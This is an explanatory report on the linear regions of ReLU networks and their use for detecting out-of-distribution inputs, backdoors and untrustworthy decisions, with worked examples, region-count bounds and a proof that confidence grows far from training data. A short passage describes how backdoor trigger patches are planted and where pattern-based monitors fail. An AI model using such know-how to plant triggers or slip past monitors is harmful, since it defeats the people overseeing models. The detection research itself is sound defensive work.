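# Using the linear regions of neural networks to detect anomalous inputs and model behavior

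## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, through layers of simple units to produce an output, such as a score for each possible label. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed function to the result, z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

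A ReLU network divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, and on each region it computes a single affine map, that is, a linear function plus a constant. The network is nonlinear only because the map changes at the borders between regions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes the regions as tiles that cover the input space. Its analysis does not fully cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, which add attention and usually use smooth activation functions.

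*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) lists many uses researchers have found for this geometry, including predicting a network's errors and open-set detection, the task of recognizing inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data. Researchers hope that the region containing an input carries information that the network's output does not.

### Activation patterns and affine maps

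A unit's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, before the ReLU is applied. The unit is on if its pre-activation is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. An input's activation pattern lists the state of every ReLU unit in the network as a string of ones (on) and zeros (off). A region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern.

Once the pattern is fixed, the nonlinearity disappears. A unit that is on passes its pre-activation unchanged and a unit that is off passes zero, so each ReLU amounts to multiplication by 1 or by 0. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, express this with diagonal matrices that carry the ones and zeros of the pattern. For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W1, W2, W3 and biases b1, b2, b3, the output on the region is

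f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3,

where D1 and D2 hold the pattern of the first and second hidden layer. Multiplying out gives f(x) = A x + b, with A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 and b = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3. A different pattern means different D matrices, and so in general a different A and b.

The same substitution gives the shape of the region. Under a fixed pattern, the pre-activation of every unit, however deep, is an affine function g_i(x) of the input. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) defines the region as the set of inputs with g_i(x) > 0 for every unit that is on and g_i(x) ≤ 0 for every unit that is off. Each inequality keeps one side of a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a straight line. The resulting region is a convex polytope, meaning that the straight segment between any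 two of its points stays inside it.

Stargalla and colleagues count six definitions of "region" in use that are not equivalent. Some authors define a region by its activation pattern, as this report does. Others define it by the function and merge pieces that share an affine map. One small network with six hidden units, which computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), has seven regions under the first definition and three under the second. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) explain a common cause of such mergers in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. When a whole layer is off, many patterns lead to the same constant output. They also prove that regions defined by pattern are always convex, while regions defined by function need not be. The two counts are close for typical weights, but a detector that compares patterns can still report a difference between two inputs that go through the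 same affine map.

Finding the pattern and the map for one input takes little compute, because it doesn't require listing the regions first. A forward pass computes the pre-activations, and their signs are the pattern. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) computes the map with backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training. The gradient of each output with respect to the input is the corresponding row of A, and b is f(x) − A x.

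### A network with three hidden units

A network small enough to work out by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Its output is h1 + h2 − 2·h3. Three units allow eight patterns.

| Pattern | Inequalities | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − x1 − x2 |
| 110 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 |
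| 101 | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − x1 − 2·x2 |
| 100 | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 |
| 011 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − 2·x1 − x2 |
| 010 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x2 |
| 001 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | none (no such input) |
| 000 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 |

For the input (0.8, 0.6), the pre-activations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. All three are positive, so the pattern is 111. The forward pass gives 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the map 2 − x1 − x2 gives the same value. Backpropagation at this point would return the gradient (−1, −1), which gives b = 0.6 + 1.4 = 2. For the input (0.3, 0.4), the third pre-activation is −0.3, so the third unit is off and the pattern is 110. The map is then x1 + x2, and the output is 0.7. On the border between these two regions, where x1 + x2 = 1, both maps equal 1. The output is continuous at every border, but its slope changes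 abruptly. The region with pattern 110 is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other six regions are unbounded.

Pattern 001 cannot occur, because two numbers that are zero or negative cannot add up to more than 1. Impossible patterns like this are normal. The toy network of Sudjianto and colleagues has six hidden units in two layers, and only 22 of its 64 patterns appear on the square they plot. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with two hidden units whose borders are parallel. This network has three regions, because the fourth pattern would require x + y to be at least 0 and at most −1.

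Two patterns are usually compared by their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. For example, the distance is 1 between 110 and 111, and 3 between 000 and 111. Gaines and Bi show that, except when the weights are degenerate, crossing one face of a region flips exactly one unit, so patterns at Hamming distance 1 belong to neighboring regions. They also prove that a region has on average at most 2d neighbors, where d is the number of input dimensions, regardless of the network's width and depth. In the example, the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, and the bound is 4. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the bound is 1,568.

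Regions further apart in Hamming distance touch in fewer places or not at all. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that two regions can meet only where the pre-activation is exactly zero for every unit in which their patterns differ. The patterns 111 and 010 differ in the first and third units, and their regions meet at the single point (0, 1). The regions for 111 and 000 never meet, because x1, x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 cannot all be zero at once.

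The Hamming distance between two inputs' activation patterns is nevertheless a poor guide to how far apart the inputs are. The patterns for (0.49, 0.49) and (0.51, 0.51), which are close together, differ in one unit, and so do the patterns for (0.1, 0.1) and (50, 50), which are far apart.

### Max-affine splines and the work of later layers

Balestriero and Baraniuk placed these networks within the theory of splines, functions that join simple pieces together. A max-affine spline takes the largest of several affine functions at each point:

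s(x) = max over r of (a_r · x + b_r).

The slopes a_r and offsets b_r determine the whole function, including the boundaries between pieces, because each piece covers exactly the points where its affine function is the largest. A continuous piecewise affine function has this form exactly when it is convex.

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w · x + b), the larger of two affine functions. Leaky ReLU, which lets through a small fraction η of each negative value, outputs max(ηz, z), where z = w · x + b. Max-pooling, which image networks use to shrink a layer, outputs the largest value in a small window. If the window has four values, the output is the largest of four affine functions, and the record of which one was largest replaces the on/off bit. Every output of such a layer is therefore a max-affine spline of the layer's input.

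The network as a whole is usually not convex. Along the diagonal x1 = x2 = t, the output of the three-unit example rises as 2t from 0 to a peak of 1 at t = 0.5, then falls as 2 − 2t back to 0 at t = 1. A convex function cannot peak between two lower points. The output falls because of the weight −2 on the third unit, and negative weights are the general reason networks are not convex. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that if all weights after the first layer were zero or positive, the whole network would be one max-affine spline, which is convex. With weights of either sign, the network is still piecewise affine, which is all the regions require.

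Each further layer divides the regions made by earlier layers. Suppose a second hidden layer contains one unit, ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2·h3 − 0.5). Its border consists of the inputs at which the first network's output equals 0.5. The border follows a different line in each region it crosses, such as x1 + x2 = 0.5 in region 110, x1 = 0.5 in region 100, and x1 + x2 = 1.5 in region 111. Region 000 stays whole because the first network outputs 0 throughout it. The border splits each of the other six regions in two, for a total of thirteen regions.

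The segments of the new border join at the old borders, where the new border bends. Hanin and Rolnick prove that it can bend nowhere else. In the example, the segments form two separate bent lines for the same unit, one on each side of the ridge x1 + x2 = 1. A single bit of the pattern can therefore mark off distant parts of the input space, and the deeper the unit, the less its bit resembles a simple test on the input.

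*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) uses this layer-by-layer subdivision to compute the regions exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. It draws the first layer's borders, finds the affine map of each resulting region, uses that map to locate the second layer's borders in the input space, and repeats this for each later layer. The method takes about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters.

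### Layers as power diagrams

A single layer's partition can also be described as a power diagram, a weighted form of the Voronoi diagram. A Voronoi diagram assigns each location to the nearest of a set of centers. A power diagram also gives each center μ_k a weight r_k and assigns location x to the cell k for which ‖x − μ_k‖² − r_k is smallest, so increasing a center's weight enlarges its cell. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) proves that every layer built from max-affine splines divides its input space into a power diagram.

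In a ReLU layer, the sum of the pre-activations over a set of units is largest when the set contains exactly the units that are on, meaning those with positive pre-activations. The pattern at x is therefore the one that maximizes μ · x + β, where μ is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on in the pattern and β is the sum of their biases. Since ‖x − μ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 μ · x + ‖μ‖², and ‖x‖² is the same for every pattern, this is equivalent to minimizing ‖x − μ‖² − r, where r = ‖μ‖² + 2β.

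In the example, pattern 110 has center (1, 1) and weight 2, and pattern 111 has center (2, 2) and weight 6. The input (0.8, 0.6) is much closer to the first center, with a squared distance of 0.2 compared with 3.4. Subtracting the weights gives −1.8 for 110 and −2.6 for 111, so 111 has the lower value, as it should. The impossible pattern 001 has the same center as 110 but a weight of 0, so its value is always higher than that of 110 and its cell is empty.

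A cell's center can lie outside the cell, as (1, 1) does for the triangle that belongs to 110, so it isn't necessarily a typical member. In a trained image network, Balestriero, Cosentino and their coauthors saw the center for a given input move away from the input's region as depth increased. Distance to a center therefore doesn't show whether an input is ordinary. The result does explain how a network can use such a fine partition. A layer of K ReLU units may have up to 2^K cells, but K sign checks locate the right one without a search through the centers. Deeper layers divide each existing cell in the same way, with a separate power diagram for each.

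### What a detector looks for

Suppose that all the training inputs of the three-unit network lie in the triangle. The input (0.3, 0.4) then produces the output 0.7 through the usual pattern, 110. The inputs (0.7, 0.6) and (0.7, −2) also produce 0.7, but through patterns 111 and 100. A detector can therefore distinguish the three inputs by their patterns but not by their outputs. All the detectors in this field rely on the idea that a network may produce a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. Besides the pattern, a detector can use the hidden values (0.3, 0.4 and 0 for the first input), the distance to the nearest border (about 0.21 for that input) and the affine map.

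Researchers have applied the idea to three tasks. One is detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, a handwritten letter is near-OOD because it resembles the training data, while a photograph of a street is far-OOD.

Another task is to find backdoors, which are behaviors that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes the standard construction, in which the trigger is a small patch of fixed pixel values at a fixed place in the image and forces one target class whatever the rest of the image shows. The paper proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a patch that works on all inputs is, in the worst case, at least as hard as every problem in a class that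 contains NP. Practical detectors look for traces of a backdoor instead. If the patch forces its class through units that are off for ordinary images of that class, the activation pattern or the affine map may reveal the backdoor. The method in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) requires piecewise linear activation functions and data in which some of the inputs contain the trigger.

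The remaining task is runtime monitoring, in which a monitor runs beside a deployed model and warns when the training data doesn't support a decision. The aim is to assess whether each decision can be trusted, even when the input comes from exactly the expected source. Missing an unusual input that the model classifies correctly is therefore less serious than missing an ordinary-looking one that it gets wrong.

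Treating unfamiliar patterns as a sign of anomaly can flag normal inputs and miss anomalous ones. For example, (0.50, 0.49) and (0.50, 0.51) are 0.02 apart and both yield 0.99, but only the first has a pattern from the training data. Sattelberg and colleagues observe that non-empty regions typically outnumber training samples, so new patterns must be common among normal inputs. An anomalous input may also land in the triangle, where its pattern won't distinguish it from normal inputs. Measurements are needed to determine how often each error happens.

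### AUROC and FPR95

Most detectors give each input a score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs, and the user chooses the threshold above which an input counts as anomalous. One common measure of a detector's quality is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

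Suppose 20 normal inputs have the scores 2, 4, 6, ..., 40, and five anomalous inputs have the scores 15, 31, 41, 45 and 51. There are 100 pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The three highest anomalous scores exceed all 20 normal scores, which accounts for 60 pairs. The score 31 exceeds 15 normal scores, and the score 15 exceeds seven. The anomalous input therefore scores higher in 82 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 82%.

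FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where a detector correctly classifies 95% of one kind of input, and lower is better. Papers differ on whether the 95% refers to normal or anomalous inputs. Under one convention, the detector must accept 95% of the normal inputs, here 19 of 20, and FPR95 is the share of anomalous inputs that it wrongly accepts. The threshold then lies between 38 and 40, the anomalous scores 15 and 31 fall below it, and FPR95 is 2 in 5, or 40%. Under the other convention, the detector must flag 95% of the anomalous inputs, which here means all five, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. The threshold drops to just below 15, 13 of the 20 normal inputs score above it, and FPR95 is 65%. FPR95 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same convention.

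Neither measure accounts for how rare anomalies are in use. Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous. At the first of the two thresholds, the detector catches 60% of anomalous inputs and flags 5% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 60 and wrongly flags 4,995, so only about one flagged input in 84 is anomalous.

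## How many regions there are, and what that means for a detector

A detector can compare a new input's region with the regions of the training examples. The comparison is useful only if normal inputs keep falling into those regions, which depends in part on how many regions the network has.

### One layer of units

In a network with one hidden layer, the border of each unit is a single hyperplane. Counting the regions therefore means asking how many pieces n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into, which is how *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) framed the problem. The answer is at most

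C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from a 1975 theorem by the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky. A layer reaches the maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, note that randomly drawn hyperplanes are almost surely in general position, so the maximum is also the usual count.

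For lines in the plane, the formula follows from drawing the lines one at a time. Before the first line there is one region. The k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier lines at different points, which cut it into k segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two. The k-th line thus adds k regions. After n lines the total is

1 + (1 + 2 + ... + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2.

For n = 3 this gives 7 regions, as in the three-unit example above. For n = 100 it gives 5,051, a tiny fraction of the 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible 100-bit strings.

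The same argument also works in higher dimensions. A new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions. The earlier hyperplanes cut it into pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. If R(n, d) is the number of regions formed by n hyperplanes in d dimensions, then R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1), and the sum above satisfies this rule. When n is much larger than d, R(n, d) is roughly n^d/d!.

When d is at least n, the sum includes every C(n, j) and equals 2^n, so all patterns occur, because n linearly independent weight vectors allow any combination of pre-activations and therefore of signs. More than d vectors in d dimensions cannot be independent, and Hu and Zhang (2018), in *Nearly-tight Bounds on Linear Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use this to explain why growth slows from exponential to polynomial once the units outnumber the inputs.

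Image networks often have more inputs than units in their first layer. A network that takes 28 by 28 pixel images has 784 inputs, so a first layer of 100 units produces all 2^100 patterns somewhere in the input space. Some patterns may occur only at pixel values that no real image has.

### How depth can multiply regions

Montúfar and colleagues show that adding layers can multiply the number of linear regions by folding the input space. A layer folds the space when it maps several separate parts of it to the same outputs. Every border that later layers add then appears once in each of those parts.

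The simplest case has one input between 0 and 1 and two units per layer, combined as

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The function t(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6. The next layer's weights can do the subtraction, so each fold needs only one layer of two units. A second copy of the layer bends where t(x) = 0.5, which happens at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. Two layers therefore make four pieces, and each further layer doubles the number. Ten layers, with 20 units in total, make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units on one input makes at most 21.

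With d inputs, the construction divides the units of a layer into d groups, and each group folds one coordinate. A layer of n units can fold each coordinate ⌊n/d⌋ times (n/d rounded down), so it lays ⌊n/d⌋^d parts of the space on top of each other. For L layers of widths n_1, ..., n_L, all at least d, Montúfar and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n_1/d⌋^d × ... × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × [C(n_L, 0) + ... + C(n_L, d)]

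regions. Arranging 100 units on two inputs as ten layers of ten gives 25^9 × 56, or about 2.1 × 10^14, compared with 5,051 for the same units in one layer.

This result is about the best possible weights. Small changes to those weights do not destroy any regions, so randomly drawn weights have some chance of reaching the same count, but Montúfar and colleagues add that the chance may be very small.

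A simple upper limit for any ReLU network with N units is 2^N, the number of possible patterns. *A General Computational Framework to Measure the Expressiveness of Complex Networks* (2020) lists a series of tighter limits from 2017 to 2019. One of them, from *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), is the sum of

C(n_1, j_1) × C(n_2, j_2) × ... × C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j_1, ..., j_L that satisfy two conditions. Each j_l is between 0 and the smaller of d and n_l, and j_l + j_k is at most n_k for every earlier layer k. For ten layers of ten units on two inputs, the second condition never takes effect and the limit is 56^10, or about 3.0 × 10^17. The true maximum for this network therefore lies within a factor of about 1,400, whereas 2^100 is too high by at least 12 orders of magnitude.

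The second condition matters when an early layer is narrow or has many units off. Suppose a network again has two inputs, with one unit in the first layer and ten in the second. Multiplying the single-layer counts gives 2 × 56 = 112, but the tighter limit is 12. When the first unit is off, the second layer receives a constant, so there is one region. When it is on, the second layer receives a single number, and its ten units can divide that number's range into at most 11 intervals.

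### How many regions ordinary networks have

The folding weights are unusual. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, for randomly initialized networks, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. Goujon and colleagues extended this kind of result to other piecewise linear activation functions and again found no exponential growth with depth.

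In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick bound the count in the full input space. If a network has N units and d inputs, with N at least d, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^d / d!,

where T is a constant. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The weights and biases are random and have continuous distributions.
- No two connections share a weight. This excludes convolutional networks, for which Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result but have not checked the details.
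- The gradient of each unit's pre-activation with respect to the input stays moderate on average.
- The biases do not cluster too tightly around particular values.

The bound applies to cubes above a minimum size, and T depends on the limits set by the last two assumptions. If N is at most d, the bound is 2^N, which is the total number of possible activation patterns.

The proof is easiest to understand with one input, where a unit adds a border at each point where its pre-activation crosses zero. A unit adds many borders only if its pre-activation swings back and forth across zero many times. With a random bias, this is likely only if the swings are large, which requires steep slopes. The folding example has steep slopes because each layer doubles the slope, which reaches 1,024 after ten layers. For weights like these, T would be so large that the bound would be too loose to be useful.

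Hanin and Rolnick also give a heuristic argument that wide networks of any depth with N units and d inputs have about N^d/d! regions on average. By this estimate, 100 units on two inputs make about 5,000 regions, whether the units form one layer or ten.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradients stay moderate during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tested this by experiment. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, fell slightly, then recovered, and never grew exponentially over 20 passes through the data. They also trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for points in the plane, a task where extra regions should help. The predicted count was 96²/2 = 4,608. Training raised the count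 by only a small constant factor, though the increase was larger when there was more to memorize.

The task can still affect how finely a network divides a given area. Humayun and colleagues trained one network to represent a simple outline and another, with the same architecture, to represent a more intricate one. The second network had significantly more regions in the part of the plane they examined.

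These averages are low only compared with the maximum. The estimate N^d/d! gives about 10^1205 regions for a network with 10,000 units and 784 inputs, far more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

### The cost of an exact count

For one layer whose hyperplanes are in general position, the formula gives the exact count. Stargalla and colleagues prove that without this condition, counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a task with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The hard cases come from specially aligned hyperplanes, such as those whose weights encode the connections of a graph.

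Deciding whether a network has more than one region is already NP-hard with two hidden layers, if regions are defined by the function. With three or more, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within a factor of 2^d unless P = NP. These proofs don't cover regions defined by activation pattern. Stargalla and colleagues show that those can be counted with a modest amount of memory by going through all 2^N patterns and checking whether any input produces each one. Each check takes polynomial time, but the full count takes exponential time.

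Practical algorithms avoid most impossible patterns by moving from one region to the next. The method of Gaines and Bi starts with the pattern of any input. For each unit, it solves a linear program, a standard optimization problem with linear constraints, to determine whether the unit's border forms a face of the current region. If it does, flipping that unit's bit gives the pattern of a neighboring region, which the method adds to a queue if it is new. It repeats these steps for each pattern in the queue until none remain. Each region requires one linear program per unit, so the total computation grows with the number of regions.

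Gaines and Bi ran this search on networks they trained to separate three clusters of synthetic points. The table shows their average counts for networks with five inputs and layers of 16 units. The last two columns show what the formulas above give for the same networks.

| Hidden layers | Regions found | Same number of units in one layer | Possible with folding weights (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
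| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 1.7 million |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 407 million |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 98.8 billion |

The number of regions in the trained networks stays close to the single-layer count, as Hanin and Rolnick's estimate predicts. With four layers, the trained networks have about 1/20,000 as many regions as folding weights could produce.

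The largest of these networks has 64 units. Gaines and Bi could not complete the search for a network with 128 units, which predicts California house prices from eight inputs. They stopped after 8 million regions, while the single-layer formula gives about 1.5 trillion for 128 units and eight inputs. They completed the search for MNIST, but only for the last three layers, which had eight units each and received five numbers instead of the 784 pixels.

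SplineCam, the method of Humayun and colleagues, handles far larger networks because it works on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Each first-layer hyperplane crosses the slice in at most a line, so the number of regions no longer depends mainly on the number of inputs. For a randomly initialized layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. It takes far longer per region on VGG16, which is much deeper. A slice can pass through a few chosen images, but it misses almost all others.

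### Why the total says nothing about one input

A detector doesn't need a full list of regions, since a forward pass is enough to find the pattern of any one input.

Even if the total number of regions were known, it would not help identify anomalous inputs, because it is the same for every input. Hanin and Rolnick's results also suggest that the total depends far more on the number of units than on what the network has learned. Networks that memorize random labels have only somewhat more regions than networks trained on correct labels, so there is little reason to expect a backdoor to change the total noticeably.

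The total number of regions doesn't determine how finely the network divides the space around a particular input. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying every bias by the same positive constant stretches the partition without changing the number of regions. If the constant is 10, each region becomes ten times as wide in every direction, and an input that had many borders nearby may now have none. A detector therefore needs a quantity measured for each input, such as its activation pattern or its distance to the nearest border.

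### Why exact matching fails

The most direct way to use patterns is to store the pattern of every training example and flag any input whose pattern is not on the list. The huge number of regions suggests that this would flag nearly everything, but doesn't prove it, because real images occupy a very small part of the input space and could in principle share a few thousand regions.

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) found that, across a variety of models, almost every region contained at most one training example, so nearly every example had its own activation pattern. This result depends on model size, training length and the number of examples, and a small enough network will put many examples in the same region.

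If almost every training example is alone in its region, the detector will flag almost every new normal input. Suppose that 59,000 of 60,000 training examples, or about 98%, each have a region to themselves. If any one of these were left off the list, its pattern would match none of the others, and the detector would flag it. A new normal input comes from the same source as the training examples, so its chance of being flagged should also be about 98%.

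Even if such a detector flagged every anomalous input, its AUROC would be 50.8%, barely better than guessing. It gives only two scores, familiar and unfamiliar, so most pairs of one anomalous and one normal input would be ties, which are usually counted as half a success. More training data helps only when new examples start to fall into regions that earlier examples occupy, and with 10^1205 regions this may take far more data than anyone could collect.

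Practical detectors therefore have to use a less detailed pattern, so that many normal inputs count as alike. One way is to use only some of the units. Ten units have at most 1,024 patterns, so 60,000 training examples would average at least 58 per pattern. But an anomalous input can then match a normal pattern more easily, because the detector ignores differences in the other units.

A detector can also keep all the units but accept patterns close to a stored one. The number of strings within Hamming distance r of a pattern of N bits is C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, r), the same sum that counts the regions of a single layer. With 100 units and a tolerance of two bits, each stored pattern covers 5,051 strings. The patterns of 60,000 examples then cover at most about 303 million of the 1.3 × 10^30 possible strings. A tolerance of a few bits is therefore still very strict, unless the patterns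 of normal inputs lie close together.

He and colleagues give some reason to think that they do. They grouped or classified inputs by their patterns alone, using simple methods such as k-nearest neighbors, which assigns an input the most common label among the closest stored examples. These methods reached fairly good accuracy on both training and test data. The test inputs must therefore have had patterns similar to those of training examples from the same class, even though exact matches were rare.

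## Unbounded regions and false confidence far from the training data

Six of the seven regions in the three-unit example are unbounded, so each contains inputs arbitrarily far from any training data. A network applies the same affine map throughout each region, which usually makes a classifier's confidence approach 100% as inputs move farther out in an unbounded region.

### The high-confidence theorem

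A classifier with K classes outputs K numbers called logits, f_1(x), ..., f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f_1(x)) + ... + exp(f_K(x))).

A classifier's confidence is its largest probability, which depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a difference of 12 gives 99.9994%.

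*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every input x, the network's confidence at tx tends to 1 as t grows. Increasing t moves the input away from the origin along the ray through x. The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region, where Vx + a is the network's affine map on that region and V has one row per class.

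The proof first shows that from some t onward, the ray stays in a single region. Regions are convex, so the ray can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray crosses only finitely many borders.

On that region, the logit of class k is t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Let m be the class with the largest v_k · x. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_m) gives

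p_m(tx) = 1 / (1 + sum over k ≠ m of exp(t(v_k − v_m) · x + a_k − a_m)).

Every (v_k − v_m) · x is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero and p_m tends to 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest v_k · x. Because the rows differ, ties occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, so the theorem holds for almost every input.

The example network becomes a two-class classifier if class A has the logit f = h1 + h2 − 2·h3 and class B always has the logit 0. On the ray t(0.8, 0.6), the first two units are on for every positive t, and the third turns on once 1.4t exceeds 1, at about t = 0.714. Beyond that point the pattern stays 111, and f = 2 − 1.4t falls without limit as t grows. At t = 1, the classifier predicts class A with 65% confidence. At t = 10, the input is (8, 6), f is −12, and the classifier predicts class B with 99.9994% confidence.

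The example also contains both kinds of exception. In region 000, f is 0 everywhere, so the two rows of V are identical and the confidence stays at 50% no matter how far out the input is. On the ray t(2, −1), f equals 2 for every t above 1, and the confidence stays at 88%. Turning this ray slightly in either direction makes f rise or fall without limit.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't solve this problem. It divides all logits by a constant, so confidence still approaches 1, only more slowly. The input also doesn't have to be very far from the training data. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by growing factors until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

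The theorem covers all piecewise affine networks, including those with leaky ReLU, max-pooling and convolutions. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) notes that layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer for each input, prevents the effect by keeping the logits bounded. Batch normalization may not prevent it, because it keeps logits bounded only on the training data. No equivalent proof exists for smooth activation functions, but similar behavior can occur. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a network using GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, whose output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit levels off on one side.

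### What a pattern misses along a ray

The inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (8, 6) have the same pattern, so their Hamming distance is 0. A detector that uses only the pattern must give them the same score, whether it looks for exact matches, allows a few differing bits or compares an input with its nearest neighbors. If it accepts (0.8, 0.6), it also accepts (8000, 6000). The other signals differ in what they reveal:

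| Signal | (0.8, 0.6) | (8, 6) | (−1, −1) | (−10, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 111 | 111 | 000 | 000 |
| Affine map | 2 − x1 − x2 | 2 − x1 − x2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden values | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 8, 6, 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Distance to nearest border | 0.28 | 6 | 1 | 10 |

All inputs in a linear region share the same activation pattern and affine map, so neither shows how far an input in that region is from the training data. Hidden values usually grow along a ray, so upper limits on them can catch many distant inputs. These limits fail in region 000, where every unit is off and the hidden values stay at zero. The distance to the nearest region border grows in both pairs.

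The activation pattern changes along a ray from the origin only because of the network's biases. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every pre-activation by t, which leaves all the signs unchanged. An image and a copy at half its brightness therefore have the same pattern in such a network.

A pattern detector can still flag a distant input if the ray ends in a region without training data. In the example, if all the training inputs lie in the triangle (region 110), every ray eventually leaves the triangle, and a detector that accepts only pattern 110 flags every input outside it. The weakness therefore depends on whether the regions that contain training data are unbounded.

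### Testing whether a region is unbounded

Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test for the region around any chosen input. Write the region's inequalities as Wx ≤ c, with one row of W for each unit. The region is unbounded exactly when some nonzero direction u satisfies Wu ≤ 0, because moving along u then never violates an inequality. The test has two parts:

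- Check whether any nonzero u satisfies Wu = 0. If one does, the region is unbounded.
- Otherwise, use a linear program to look for numbers y_i, all at least 1, with Wᵀy = 0. The region is bounded if they exist and unbounded if they don't.

To see why such a y rules out an escape direction, suppose Wu ≤ 0 for some direction u. The sum of y_i(Wu)_i equals (Wᵀy) · u, which is 0. No term in the sum is positive and every y_i is at least 1, so each (Wu)_i must be 0, which the first check has already ruled out. The converse follows from Stiemke's lemma, a 1915 result on linear inequalities.

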